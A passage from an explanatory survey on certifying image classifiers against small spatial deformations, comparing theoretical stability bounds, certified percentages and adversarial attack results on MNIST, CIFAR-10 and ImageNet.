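For a shift of the whole image, the bound has only its first term, which is small when the window is wide. For other flows, the bound depends mainly on the flow's steepness, or how fast it varies. This is a theoretical reason to limit steepness as well as displacement. The theorem also requires the steepness to be at most 0.5 pixel per pixel, which rules out flows like the ±0.3 checkerboard, where neighbours differ by 0.6.

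The later paper *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* (2022) examines how smooth the flow has to be and finds that a flow with a limited slope is the borderline case. Slightly smoother flows obey a bound proportional to their size, but slightly rougher ones need not, and the borderline case remains open.

Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, extend the idea to convolutional kernels, which build up features layer by layer as a convolutional network does. They also derive a bound for ordinary ReLU networks with learned filters. Let $F$ be the gap between the predicted label's logit and another label's. With $n$ layers and a final averaging width $s$,

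$$|F(x_f)-F(x)|\le \|v\|\prod_k\|W_k\|\left(C_1(1+n)\,\|\nabla f\|_\infty+\frac{C_2}{s}\,\|f\|_\infty\right)\|x\| .$$

Here $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which layer $k$'s filters can amplify their input, and $v$ holds the final weights that produce the gap. The constant $C_1$ grows quickly with filter size, which favours small filters and many layers.

In principle, this could certify a label, because no allowed flow can change the prediction if the right-hand side is smaller than the original gap for every other label. In practice, the product of the amplification factors makes the bound far too large. For example, a four-layer network might have layers that each amplify by at most 2 and a final weight vector of length 1. For an image with an L2 norm of 9, a flow with a steepness of 0.1, a largest displacement of 0.3 pixel and an averaging width of 16 would give a bound of about 75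 even if both constants were 1, while a typical gap might be 10.

Bietti and Mairal say ordinary training makes these factors hard to control. Their bound also covers the worst possible image, so it doesn't depend on how the network behaves on the image being tested. Stable features don't guarantee a stable label either, because large weights in the final layer can turn a small change in the features into a large change in the logits.

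### Certified limits and successful attacks

On CIFAR-10, the deterministic certificates cover displacements at which attacks succeed. Ruoss and colleagues certified 56% of images against flows of up to 0.3 pixel per component, which include all the flows Zhang and Wang used to defeat an undefended network. But the certified network is only 43.6% accurate before any attack. Under Zhang and Wang's flow attack, their PGD-trained network was still 45.6% accurate and their flow-trained network 70.8%. Either would give a user more correct labels, but there is no proof that a better attack wouldn't lower its accuracy.

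On MNIST, ADef needed a largest displacement of 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on average to fool undefended networks. For a small network with 94.5% accuracy, MILP certified 74% of images when each flow vector was at most 0.5 pixel long, 33% at 0.7 and 13% at 0.9. Alaifari and colleagues' best PGD-trained network kept 91.8% accuracy under ADef with a limit of 3 pixels. These are different networks, but the comparison shows that the share of images proved safe can be far below the share that survive an attack. At displacements of a pixel or more, neither method gives a good estimate of how many images are safe.

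For ImageNet photographs, where ADef needed 0.60 pixel on average, neither Ruoss and colleagues nor Alfarra and colleagues report a certificate for free flows.

Two papers instead certify motions with few parameters. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) adds the geometric transformation to the network as a first layer, so an existing verifier can check both together. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers the distortions that a moving camera produces. For a camera roll of up to 5 degrees, which rotates the picture, it verified 61% of MNIST cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases. For a pitch of up to 5 degrees, which tilts the view up or down, it verified 5% and 10%. It verified no cases for networks that classify traffic signs, and 178 runs on those networks timed out.

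Certificates of this kind don't cover local bending, and the limits in free-flow certificates are still too small to include most rotations. Rotating an MNIST image by only 3 degrees moves its corners about 0.7 pixel both horizontally and vertically, while the largest limit in the table of deterministic results is 0.5 pixel per component. Ruoss and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of certificate by passing their pixel intervals to a verifier for rotations, which would cover an image that is bent and then rotated.
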